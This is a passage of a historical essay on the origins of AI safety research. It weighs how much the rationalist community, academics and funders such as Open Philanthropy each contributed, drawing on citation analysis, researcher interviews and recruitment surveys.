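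Only about 15 of the 170 references in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are to work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or people at their two institutes. Most of those appear only in the introduction or in a survey of related efforts near the end. About four are cited in the discussion of the five problems, all under side effects and reward hacking, where Amodei and colleagues said they had found less earlier work. Most of the other references are to well-developed methods for problems that machine learning researchers already recognised.

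In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues distance themselves from the rationalists. They place MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community", say that extreme scenarios can make the discussion needlessly speculative, and cite critics of Bostrom. They may have believed this about extreme scenarios, or wanted to win over sceptical colleagues, or both. Their personal ties to the rationalists were closer than their references suggest. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and they thank Dewey, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, the effective altruist philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, among others. They also credit informal essays by Steinhardt and Christiano with inspiring parts of the paper.

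The five problems became a common starting point, even for critics. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of them to real cases and looked for aspects that the framework did not adequately address.

### Learning from human feedback

A year later Christiano and Amodei helped turn the idea of scalable oversight into a working method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent used the predictions as its reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's activity. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a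 backflip, a task with no obvious scoring rule.

The network predicts a total reward for each clip. If the totals are *a* for clip A and *b* for clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)). Equal totals give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published this method of turning comparisons into scores in 1952, and chess ratings use a similar one.

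Most of the rest also had academic forerunners, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in detail. They say they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, who published versions of it in 2012 and 2014. But Akrour's group worked on much simpler tasks, assumed that the reward depended in a simple way on features a researcher had chosen by hand, and asked people to compare whole runs instead of short clips. Christiano's group asked for comparisons in a way that closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, who tested their method on simulated human answers. Knox and Stone had trained agents on feedback from real people as early as 2009.

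Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an outside survey, similarly describes their paper as an extension of earlier methods.

The rationalists' claim to some of the credit for this work therefore rests on its motives and on Christiano. The paper's introduction cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* on the danger of AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. It also says that many useful tasks have goals that are hard to write down, and that solving this problem would let reinforcement learning do far more, a reason that would appeal to any machine learning researcher. Several other groups were scaling up related methods at the time, including methods that infer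 a reward by watching experts.

### What the published literature contains

Tracing a few papers reveals little about a whole field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the literature systematically. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The refined search returned 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They read the combined set and kept 383.

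Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed by the kind of risk each one addressed. The largest of their eight groups dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", covered subjects close to MIRI's, including corrigibility, agents that rewrite their own code and the containment of superintelligence. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and that the field is too broad to be associated mainly with existential risk.

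Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so a search for it will turn up many papers on noisy data, even though the reviewers dropped those that showed no concern for safe AI. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as they acknowledge, and most preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *Concrete Problems* was itself a preprint, but it was included as one of the 11 starting papers. More importantly, the literature in 2023 does not show who started the field. The number of papers had been growing since 2016, and many of the later authors could have joined a field founded by a smaller group.

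Roytburg and Miller give nearly the opposite history, in which AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". This is background to their study, whose findings are about how safety and ethics researchers collaborate. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to filter 102,329 conference papers, none older than 2020, down to 6,442 whose authors they analysed. Only 609 of the papers mixed safety and ethics vocabulary, and 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists. The few links between the two communities depended heavily on a small number of well-connected people.

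Roytburg and Miller offer little support for the history itself. To link reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, they cite a book he published in 2025, nine years after *Concrete Problems*. To link scalable oversight to superintelligence, they cite a TED talk by Bostrom. They also drew their safety keywords, which include "corrigibility" and "oracle AI", from surveys that cover the five problems. Their method therefore finds the safety community partly by searching for vocabulary that the rationalists and Amodei's group helped create. This is a reasonable way to find the community, but it isn't independent evidence of where the community came from.

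### A separate publishing system

Both studies rely mainly on formal publications, but many safety researchers publish elsewhere. Celia Ford writes in Transformer that these researchers built their own system, in which newcomers can find training, funding and readers without going through a university. Some researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong. To join the AI Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong.

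Ford found reasons for the split on both sides. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told her that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Another academic compared their suspicion to that of people being recruited to a religion. Safety researchers who expected powerful AI within a few years thought peer review was too slow. The head of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Krueger had earlier asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, were busy, and didn't want to.

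Mainstream machine learning researchers also share work before journals publish it, but they post preprints that anyone in the discipline is likely to see. Forum posts reach a narrower audience, which distorts credit in both directions. A database search misses ideas that first appeared on LessWrong, such as Armstrong's post on reduced impact, while forum readers may credit their own community with things that academics did first. Ford reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, tend to "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature.

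### How much academics contributed

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to quantify that contribution. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and asked what share of their work would help to control artificial general intelligence, whether or not they intended it to. He counted research on the safety of present systems and research that makes them both more capable and safer, then multiplied both by the fraction of short-term safety work that would still be useful in the long term.

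Nobody knows these fractions, and Leech warned readers not to trust the averages his model produced. But a rough calculation shows why he thought the total might be large. An annual review he cites found about 110 AI researchers who had published safety work in 2019, most of them effective altruists or close to the movement. Leech assumed academic work was worth 80% less per unit than work aimed directly at the problem. At that rate, 550 relevant academics would contribute as much as the 110 researchers, and 550 is only about 0.65% of 84,000.

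He also listed academic results that alignment researchers had found useful. They included AIXI (2000), a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent; inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour; Knox and Stone's work on human feedback; and adversarial training.

The first commenter, Buck, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. He thought that alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would not help much with the core problems. He guessed that effective altruists had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also noticed that Leech had named nine academic contributions from two decades, then two that he considered more significant, both made by effective altruists in a single year. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he happened to come across.

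Another commenter said that by the same reasoning animal welfare would not count as neglected, since so many academics study animals. A third accepted that general research had helped a lot, but expected it to help less as the remaining problems became more specialised.

Buck's 70% is as much a guess as Leech's 80% discount, so their exchange doesn't settle the size of the academic share. That share depends on how useful research is when it was done for some other purpose, and on how researchers are classified. Leech thought that perhaps a third of effective altruists' safety work took place at universities, and he counted all of it as effective altruist work. If he had classified researchers by employer, the academic share would have been larger.

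### Where the field's boundary lies

How much credit academics deserve also depends on which of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's two definitions of the field one uses. They defend the broad definition, which includes thousands of people who work on bias, privacy or unreliable classifiers, so the rationalists are a small group among many. Under the narrow definition, which excludes most of those people, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute make up much of the early field.

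Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider defining AI safety by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering. They reject this definition because it would exclude, among other things, theoretical work on the orthogonality thesis and convergent goals. The definition would leave the rationalists almost no credit for creating the field, since they mostly wrote theory.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say they wanted a definition that explains why existing research belongs together and that helps to reduce harm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise hope that a broader conception will bring in people who doubt the existential risk, and more funding with them. These may be good reasons to define the field broadly from now on, but they have no bearing on who built it. Applied to the 1990s, the broad definition would include researchers who did not know they belonged to such a field.

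People have had practical reasons for using the narrow definition too. Effective altruists prefer causes that others neglect, and a narrow count makes AI safety look very neglected. Leech quotes an estimate from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem in 2017. He also quotes a 2018 estimate of $9.09 million in spending, which left out people who worked on transparency or verification for other reasons. Numbers like these had helped persuade him that AI safety was the best cause to work on. The more recent headcount in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) also covers organisations selected for their contribution to the safety of artificial general intelligence. The narrow definition has the effect of giving the rationalists credit, though there is no sign that anyone adopted it for that purpose.

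A wide definition of the AI community can also hide what rationalists contributed. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) credits that community with the open letter that over 8,000 people signed after the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and with founding new centres for research on both fairness and safety. He counts campaigners and non-profit staff as well as AI researchers, so his definition includes many effective altruists and some rationalists, but he does not separate their part in these events from anyone else's.

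The narrow definition suits the dispute over credit better, because both sides are mainly arguing about who got people to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Under that definition, the field drew on García and Fernández's survey and the statistics of distributional shift, but neither is an early example of it. Both are still evidence against any claim that the rationalists built the field alone. Even researchers who took up human feedback because they feared superintelligence used a formula from 1952 and an approach that Akrour and colleagues had already tried.

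## How leading researchers say they came to the subject

The main evidence for why researchers took up AI safety is what they have said in interviews, essays and surveys, since reference lists show only whose results they used. Transformer's report that many prominent researchers found Yudkowsky's writings formative rests on such testimony. Researchers differ a good deal in how much they credit the rationalists, and even those who read Yudkowsky first often give more weight to something that happened later.

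### Starting with rationalist writing

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, describes a clearly rationalist route into AI safety. At 14, probably around 2013, he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer programme on rationality, and got to know people in the community. He told this to Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026).

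Even so, he expected at the time to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". In his second year at Cambridge, where he belonged to the effective altruism group, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more instead of waiting until he was certain. The adviser also connected him with people doing safety work, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to ask about it. After graduating in 2020, he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He chose instead to spend a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and then joined Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him. From then on, he says, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in the field.

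Nanda's path to AI safety began with Yudkowsky's fiction, about seven years before his first safety job. But effective altruists and AI companies were behind most of the later steps, and he came close to turning away from the field at least once.

Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS training programme, read the same serial and LessWrong at high school. He began to expect powerful AI soon only around 2020, when he met the idea again through effective altruism. By then he had been a climate activist and had modelled nuclear winters. When Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he put his university's effective altruism group first, followed by *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and a 2022 workshop on AI risk. He put the Harry Potter serial fourth, although Yudkowsky's writing was the earliest of these influences.

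Others in Bergal's post were worried about AI before they met anyone who worked on it. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and might go badly, but he did not know the field existed. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, though he assumed he would not live to see it. Both already had the basic idea, but they give much of the credit for entering the field to safety-minded students they met at Harvard, who gave them colleagues and a way to start.

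Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, came to the subject through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which somebody handed him in his first week at university in 2015. He then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. Whether he counts as a rationalist recruit depends on how one classifies Bostrom, as it does for everyone who came to the subject through that book.

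Some of these people also guessed what would have happened otherwise. Hobbhahn said that Apollo definitely would not exist without MATS, where he worked out Apollo's research agenda and found its first staff. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought that having friends at Oxford who already cared about AI safety might have brought forward her interest by six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell believed he would probably have found his way into governance work anyway, but more slowly. If Brewer and Hazell are typical, whoever recruits someone often deserves credit for months or years of that person's work rather than a whole career. But these guesses deserve less trust than people's memories of which books they read, because people have no special knowledge of what they would otherwise have done.

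### Paul Christiano and Jan Leike

Christiano was posting on LessWrong in 2010, so the evidence for his connection with the rationalists does not depend on his memory. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk, he finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. He had encountered rationalist writing at least seven years before he joined an AI company, and about three years before his first significant alignment research.

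Christiano did not simply adopt the rationalists' views. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) lists several key disagreements between him and MIRI's researchers. He thought that there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, and that most people's lack of worry about AI did not show they would stay unworried as it approached human level. He has also told 80,000 Hours that his overall picture of alignment had changed "a ton" in six years. The rationalists can take credit for introducing him to the problem, or at least for giving him a place to discuss it, but not necessarily for his later conclusions.

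Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on learning from human feedback, is harder to classify. When Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked about his career path in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, he described an academic one. He had studied mathematics and computer science at Freiburg, then taken a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Six months at the Future of Humanity Institute led to a job at DeepMind.

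Leike gave an earlier starting point in a 2019 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. Asked how he first became interested, he dated his interest in the safety of artificial general intelligence to about 2012, when he was working on software verification for a master's degree, wondering what to do with his career, and "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He then came across AIXI, which he liked because it was possible to prove things about it.

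Leike does not say which sites or authors he was reading in 2012. He may have been reading LessWrong, one of the few places that discussed the subject then, but AIXI came from an academic. His documented contact with MIRI came later, during his doctorate, when he worked with its researchers on a puzzle about agents that have to predict each other. AIXI is designed for surroundings that a computer program could simulate, but no program can compute AIXI itself, so it cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI. Leike and his collaborators defined a variant that can. This work shows that he shared some of MIRI's interests, but he soon moved away from them. By 2018 he thought experiments were more valuable than theory, and told Wiblin and Harris that AI safety questions were just machine learning questions.

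Leike's answers in the two interviews are consistent. He described his jobs when asked about them, and mentioned the reading that came before them when he was later asked about his curiosity. A historian who had only the earlier answer would probably classify him as purely a product of universities.

### Stuart Russell's two beginnings

Russell raised the subject long before he did research on it. Woodson (2020), introducing an interview with him, notes that his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first came out in 1995. Near the end, Russell and Norvig asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. This was three years before Yudkowsky's email debate with Bostrom and five years before the Singularity Institute opened. Russell kept thinking about the question, which is the subtitle of a later interview, Singularity Weblog's *Stuart Russell on Artificial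 Intelligence*.

He came to his own approach to answering it much later, according to *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article about his work. One winter evening in 2014, he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to the piece he was about to practise, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI should support moments like this one, whose value nobody could have written down in advance as an objective. *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the technical publisher O'Reilly, also places him in Paris around then, listing a visiting chair there from 2012 to 2014.

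Russell describes how the idea came to him, but not what he had already read. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about human values in 2001, and Russell had probably come across his work by 2014. The third edition of his textbook with Norvig, published around 2010, discusses Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI, although Norvig may have written that passage. *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, so a winter evening that year could have been before or after it. Russell also joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014.

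Russell seems to have encountered rationalist writing after he first asked the question but before he worked out his own answer. This is strong evidence that a leading computer scientist could see the problem without the rationalists' help. It is weaker evidence that he would have made it his main subject without them, because he had known about it for almost twenty years before making it his focus.

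### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and both began warning the public about AI in 2023. Their change of mind matters in judging who deserves credit because they had the standing to make other scientists listen, and neither needed a job or a grant from the safety community.

In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that for most of a career that began in 1986 he gave little thought to how people might misuse his research, because its results seemed far from human abilities. He later helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal and worked on discrimination and regulation. He then read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The book made him more aware of the danger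 of losing control of AI, and he understood the argument "intellectually", but he did not change course. He still expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He was glad that others were studying safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be, and GPT-4 then reasoned better still, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He had also spent over two years developing a method that might overcome the remaining weaknesses. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

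Bengio then signed the open letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and started to read more about AI safety. He had encountered the argument about four years before he changed his mind, and he did most of his reading afterwards. By his account, the technology was decisive. But he already knew the argument when the technology arrived, and that may be part of why he took ChatGPT as a warning. Other leading researchers saw the same progress and were not alarmed, and this disagreement puzzled him enough to write the essay.

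The rationalists probably influenced Bengio indirectly, through Russell's book, which appeared four years after MIRI's paper on corrigibility and dealt with the same off-switch problem. Bengio also thanks two safety researchers, David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, in his acknowledgements. This shows that he was in touch with people from the field by the time he wrote, but not that any of them persuaded him.

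Bengio's other writing makes the conversion look a little less sudden. In the preamble to *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. He may have meant the social effects of AI in general, since he goes on to mention discrimination and the concentration of power.

According to the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Hinton left Google in 2023 to spend his time warning about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander was arguing that AI companies had not invented the danger to sell their products, so he had little reason to ask where Hinton's worry came from. Bengio explains Hinton's reasoning better in his summary of a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May 2023. Hinton argued that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would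 end up superhuman, because computers can copy what they have learned to each other exactly and many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second.

This argument does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion or anything specific to MIRI. A specialist in neural networks could reach it from his own work, so Hinton is a plausible example of someone who became alarmed independently. But the argument's content is poor evidence of what he had read or whom he had been talking to.

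Even well-documented stories change in the retelling. The BBC reported in a May 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Bengio replied that he had never said so. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. Three years later, Alexander reported him as saying that he "regretted his life's work".

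### What surveys of newcomers found

Famous researchers are a small and unusual group. The most recent detailed survey of how people entered the field is from 2023, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) questioned 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal published the most common answers, and this table shows the most relevant ones.

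| Influence named among the top four | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
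| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |

Respondents mentioned Yudkowsky more than any other writer, over twice as often as MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and three times as often as Bostrom. But nearly nine in ten did not include him in their top four influences. Four rationalist influences (Yudkowsky, Lightcone, Alexander and ESPR) received 68 mentions in total, so at most about 21% of respondents named any of them, roughly the same share as named 80,000 Hours alone. Neither MIRI nor CFAR appears in the published list.

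The rationalists did somewhat better in an earlier survey. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy questioned 217 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in improving the long-term future, not only through AI. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, puts Yudkowsky's works among the influences with the most impact by several measures, along with Bostrom's and Singer's works, 80,000 Hours, effective altruism groups and the Future of Humanity Institute. Rose puts LessWrong and CFAR in a second tier, which did well on some measures and worse on others.

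However, the question was broader than how people came to AI safety. Open Philanthropy asked what had most increased the good respondents could expect to do, compared with what people of similar ability and background usually achieve. Respondents gave 867 answers, including general altruism, medical school and "my mom". A little under half clearly involved effective altruism or neighbouring communities such as the rationalists. Respondents also rated 34 organisations, writers and meeting places, none of which received more than 10% of the points.

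The same respondents also described how they first met these ideas, typically at the age of 20 and in about 2015. Another person was involved in 36% of cases, but nobody's name came up more than twice. If a friend had casually recommended Yudkowsky's serial and the respondent then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited the serial and not the friend, because any friend could have made the recommendation but no other book could have taken the serial's place. This coding is sensible, but it means that a seemingly simple count depends on a judgment about counterfactual credit.

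Some survey respondents were influenced indirectly, starting with the blog Wait But Why, whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. Others discovered two sources separately, often rationalist writing and effective altruism, and learned only later that they were connected. At least 13 people described something like this, so they might have entered the field even without one of the sources.

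LessWrong has become a much less important route into effective altruism. In the movement's 2014 community survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 that share had fallen below 10%, while the share for 80,000 Hours had grown from between 3% and 5% to 15.8%. About a fifth still said that LessWrong had been important in getting them involved. Many respondents do not work on AI, but the figures fit the pattern in the safety surveys, in which the rationalists were early and other organisations later did more of the recruiting.

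### How well the surveys fit the field in 2026

None of these surveys sampled safety researchers at random. Open Philanthropy invited people to the 2020 survey mostly because its staff or advisers knew them and thought their careers promising. It found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and that respondents were much more engaged with effective altruism than people who took the movement's general survey. Some of the names for the 2023 survey came from organisations that recruit people into the field. An engineer who came to safety through a university laboratory and never met an effective altruist was unlikely to receive either survey.

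The 2023 survey answers are also old, and Bergal warns that they mainly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. According to the headcount in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, nearly two-thirds of the field's jobs in September 2025 were created after that period.

Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter it directly. An academic told Transformer that safety has also become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. This probably lowers the rationalists' share of recent recruits, though it is unclear by how much. Some people may still be arriving through rationalist writing, since Bergal's examples of popular recent material include *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

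LessWrong's own surveys cannot show how AI safety researchers in general came to the subject, because they sample the forum's readers. More than 3,000 people answered the 2016 survey, but *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reports an unofficial one with only 61 responses. Surveys of training programmes can have a similar bias. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes one for a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which its organisers announced on LessWrong. A high proportion of LessWrong readers in such a sample would be weak evidence about the field as a whole.

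Broader surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major conferences, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Concern had clearly spread well beyond the people Open Philanthropy knew, but the survey does not show whether it had spread from the rationalists.

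### Reasons to doubt the accounts

People forget, and they tend to remember a turning point better than the slow changes around it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes rereading a post that criticised the alignment community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and discovering that he had once voted strongly against it. He was horrified, and could only guess that he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. Without the site's record of his vote, he might have remembered himself as more critical of the companies than he was.

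Where dated documents exist, they are therefore better evidence than recollections. Examples include Christiano's early posts and a 62-page record, cited by Alexander, of an October 2013 conversation in which Dario Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others. But such records show only that people were in contact. Amodei could have taken part because Yudkowsky had persuaded him, or because he was already worried and wanted to argue about what to do.

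People may also have reasons to exaggerate or hide a connection. The 2020 survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the organisations it asked about. In a survey three years later, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder's own team supported. Bergal acknowledges that the funder's name may have primed them. She also chose the personal stories in her post to persuade readers that recruiting people is worthwhile, and used Anthropic's model Claude to summarise most of them. On the other hand, a young academic who wanted a university job ten years ago had good reason not to mention a forum that senior colleagues considered fringe. It is hard to tell which bias is larger, and the balance has probably changed as the field has become more respectable.

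The available accounts mostly leave out the people who might give the least flattering ones. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts in 2023 and 2024, covered the field's mistakes. Some of the experts thought the field had been too insular, relied too much on theory or put people off with extreme views. All 17 took the danger from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several criticised MIRI, but none was from there, and its staff were not available to reply.

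Rose admits the 2020 survey is mainly about success stories. Even among these successes, respondents reacted negatively to organisations and writing associated with the rationalists more often than to others, and more often called them a hindrance. Anyone the rationalists had put off completely would not have been in the sample. The surveys can therefore count some of the people the rationalists brought in but not those they drove away, and a fair estimate of their effect on recruitment would have to subtract the people they drove away.

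## Who paid for the field and who persuaded them

Most of the people described so far needed funding for their work. Several donors published how much they gave and why, so the money is easier to trace than the recruiting. Who persuaded the donors and who received their money are separate questions, because a donor could accept the rationalists' argument about AI and still prefer to pay other people to work on it.

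### The first donors

MIRI had little money when it was still called the Singularity Institute. Its 2009 budget was $541,080, and it lost $118,803 of that to theft, which Karnofsky complained about in 2012. By 2015 its yearly income had reached $1.6 million.

The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, were among MIRI's best-known early supporters. Their individual gifts were modest by later standards. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, MIRI (2016) called it the second-largest single contribution it had ever received. Blake Borgeson had given $300,000 shortly before.

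Tallinn had clearly accepted the institute's main argument. Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed in writing what the institute had achieved and whether it deserved support. Tallinn quoted a Google researcher, Moshe Looks, who advised AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn also valued the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, as a place to spread these ideas. He hoped for more practical research, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it began behaving unexpectedly.

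Thiel's reasons are less clear. After watching him speak at Singularity Summits, Karnofsky had the impression that Thiel disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, while the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel gave money because he liked the conference or wanted to encourage ambitious technology, but this is only one listener's guess. Thiel did respect Yudkowsky's judgment, which, according to Ngo's retrospective, mattered when Thiel considered investing in DeepMind.

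In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, about six times MIRI's income that year. The institute ran a grant competition for researchers, and Christiano was among those it funded. Open Philanthropy also supported the competition, with about $1 million by Ngo's account, and separately gave the institute $100,000 for general costs.

It is unclear who first persuaded Musk, and Ngo, who traces many such connections, says he does not know how Musk got involved. In August 2014, months before the gift, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that people needed to be very careful with AI. The book probably played some part, though Musk may already have been worried when he read it. The Puerto Rico conference took place in the same year as the gift, so its organisers may have influenced him too.

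### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its grants depended heavily on the judgment of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it and, according to Coefficient Giving, left in April 2024. His is the best-documented case of a funder changing his mind about AI risk.

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. But few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments that they had not bothered to publish. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that the risks deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. He still did not think donating to the institute was a good use of money.

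Karnofsky explained why on LessWrong in 2012. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed a Friendly AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the proof of its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer active on LessWrong, pointing out that cryptographers still made mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

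Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays a good route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent makes the same sort of calculation but carries out the best action itself. Since almost all existing software could run as a tool, he expected that very advanced AI could too, and he accused the institute of encouraging people to build agents instead. Finally, he objected that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to general intelligence. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be unimportant.

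He was as critical of the organisation as of its arguments. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to support this, and they spent more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on the theory they considered urgent. He advised donors worried about human extinction to save their money for later rather than give it to the institute. Muehlhauser, who then ran it, read a draft and broadly agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained.

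Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the concerns.

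The biggest change came with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference confirmed his new view. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

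Other factors mattered less. Advances in reinforcement learning made him think agents might be easier to build than tools. MIRI had become better organised. Carl Shulman's reasoning impressed him. Sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, brought him into closer contact with effective altruists, though he thought this change in his social circle had a relatively minor effect.

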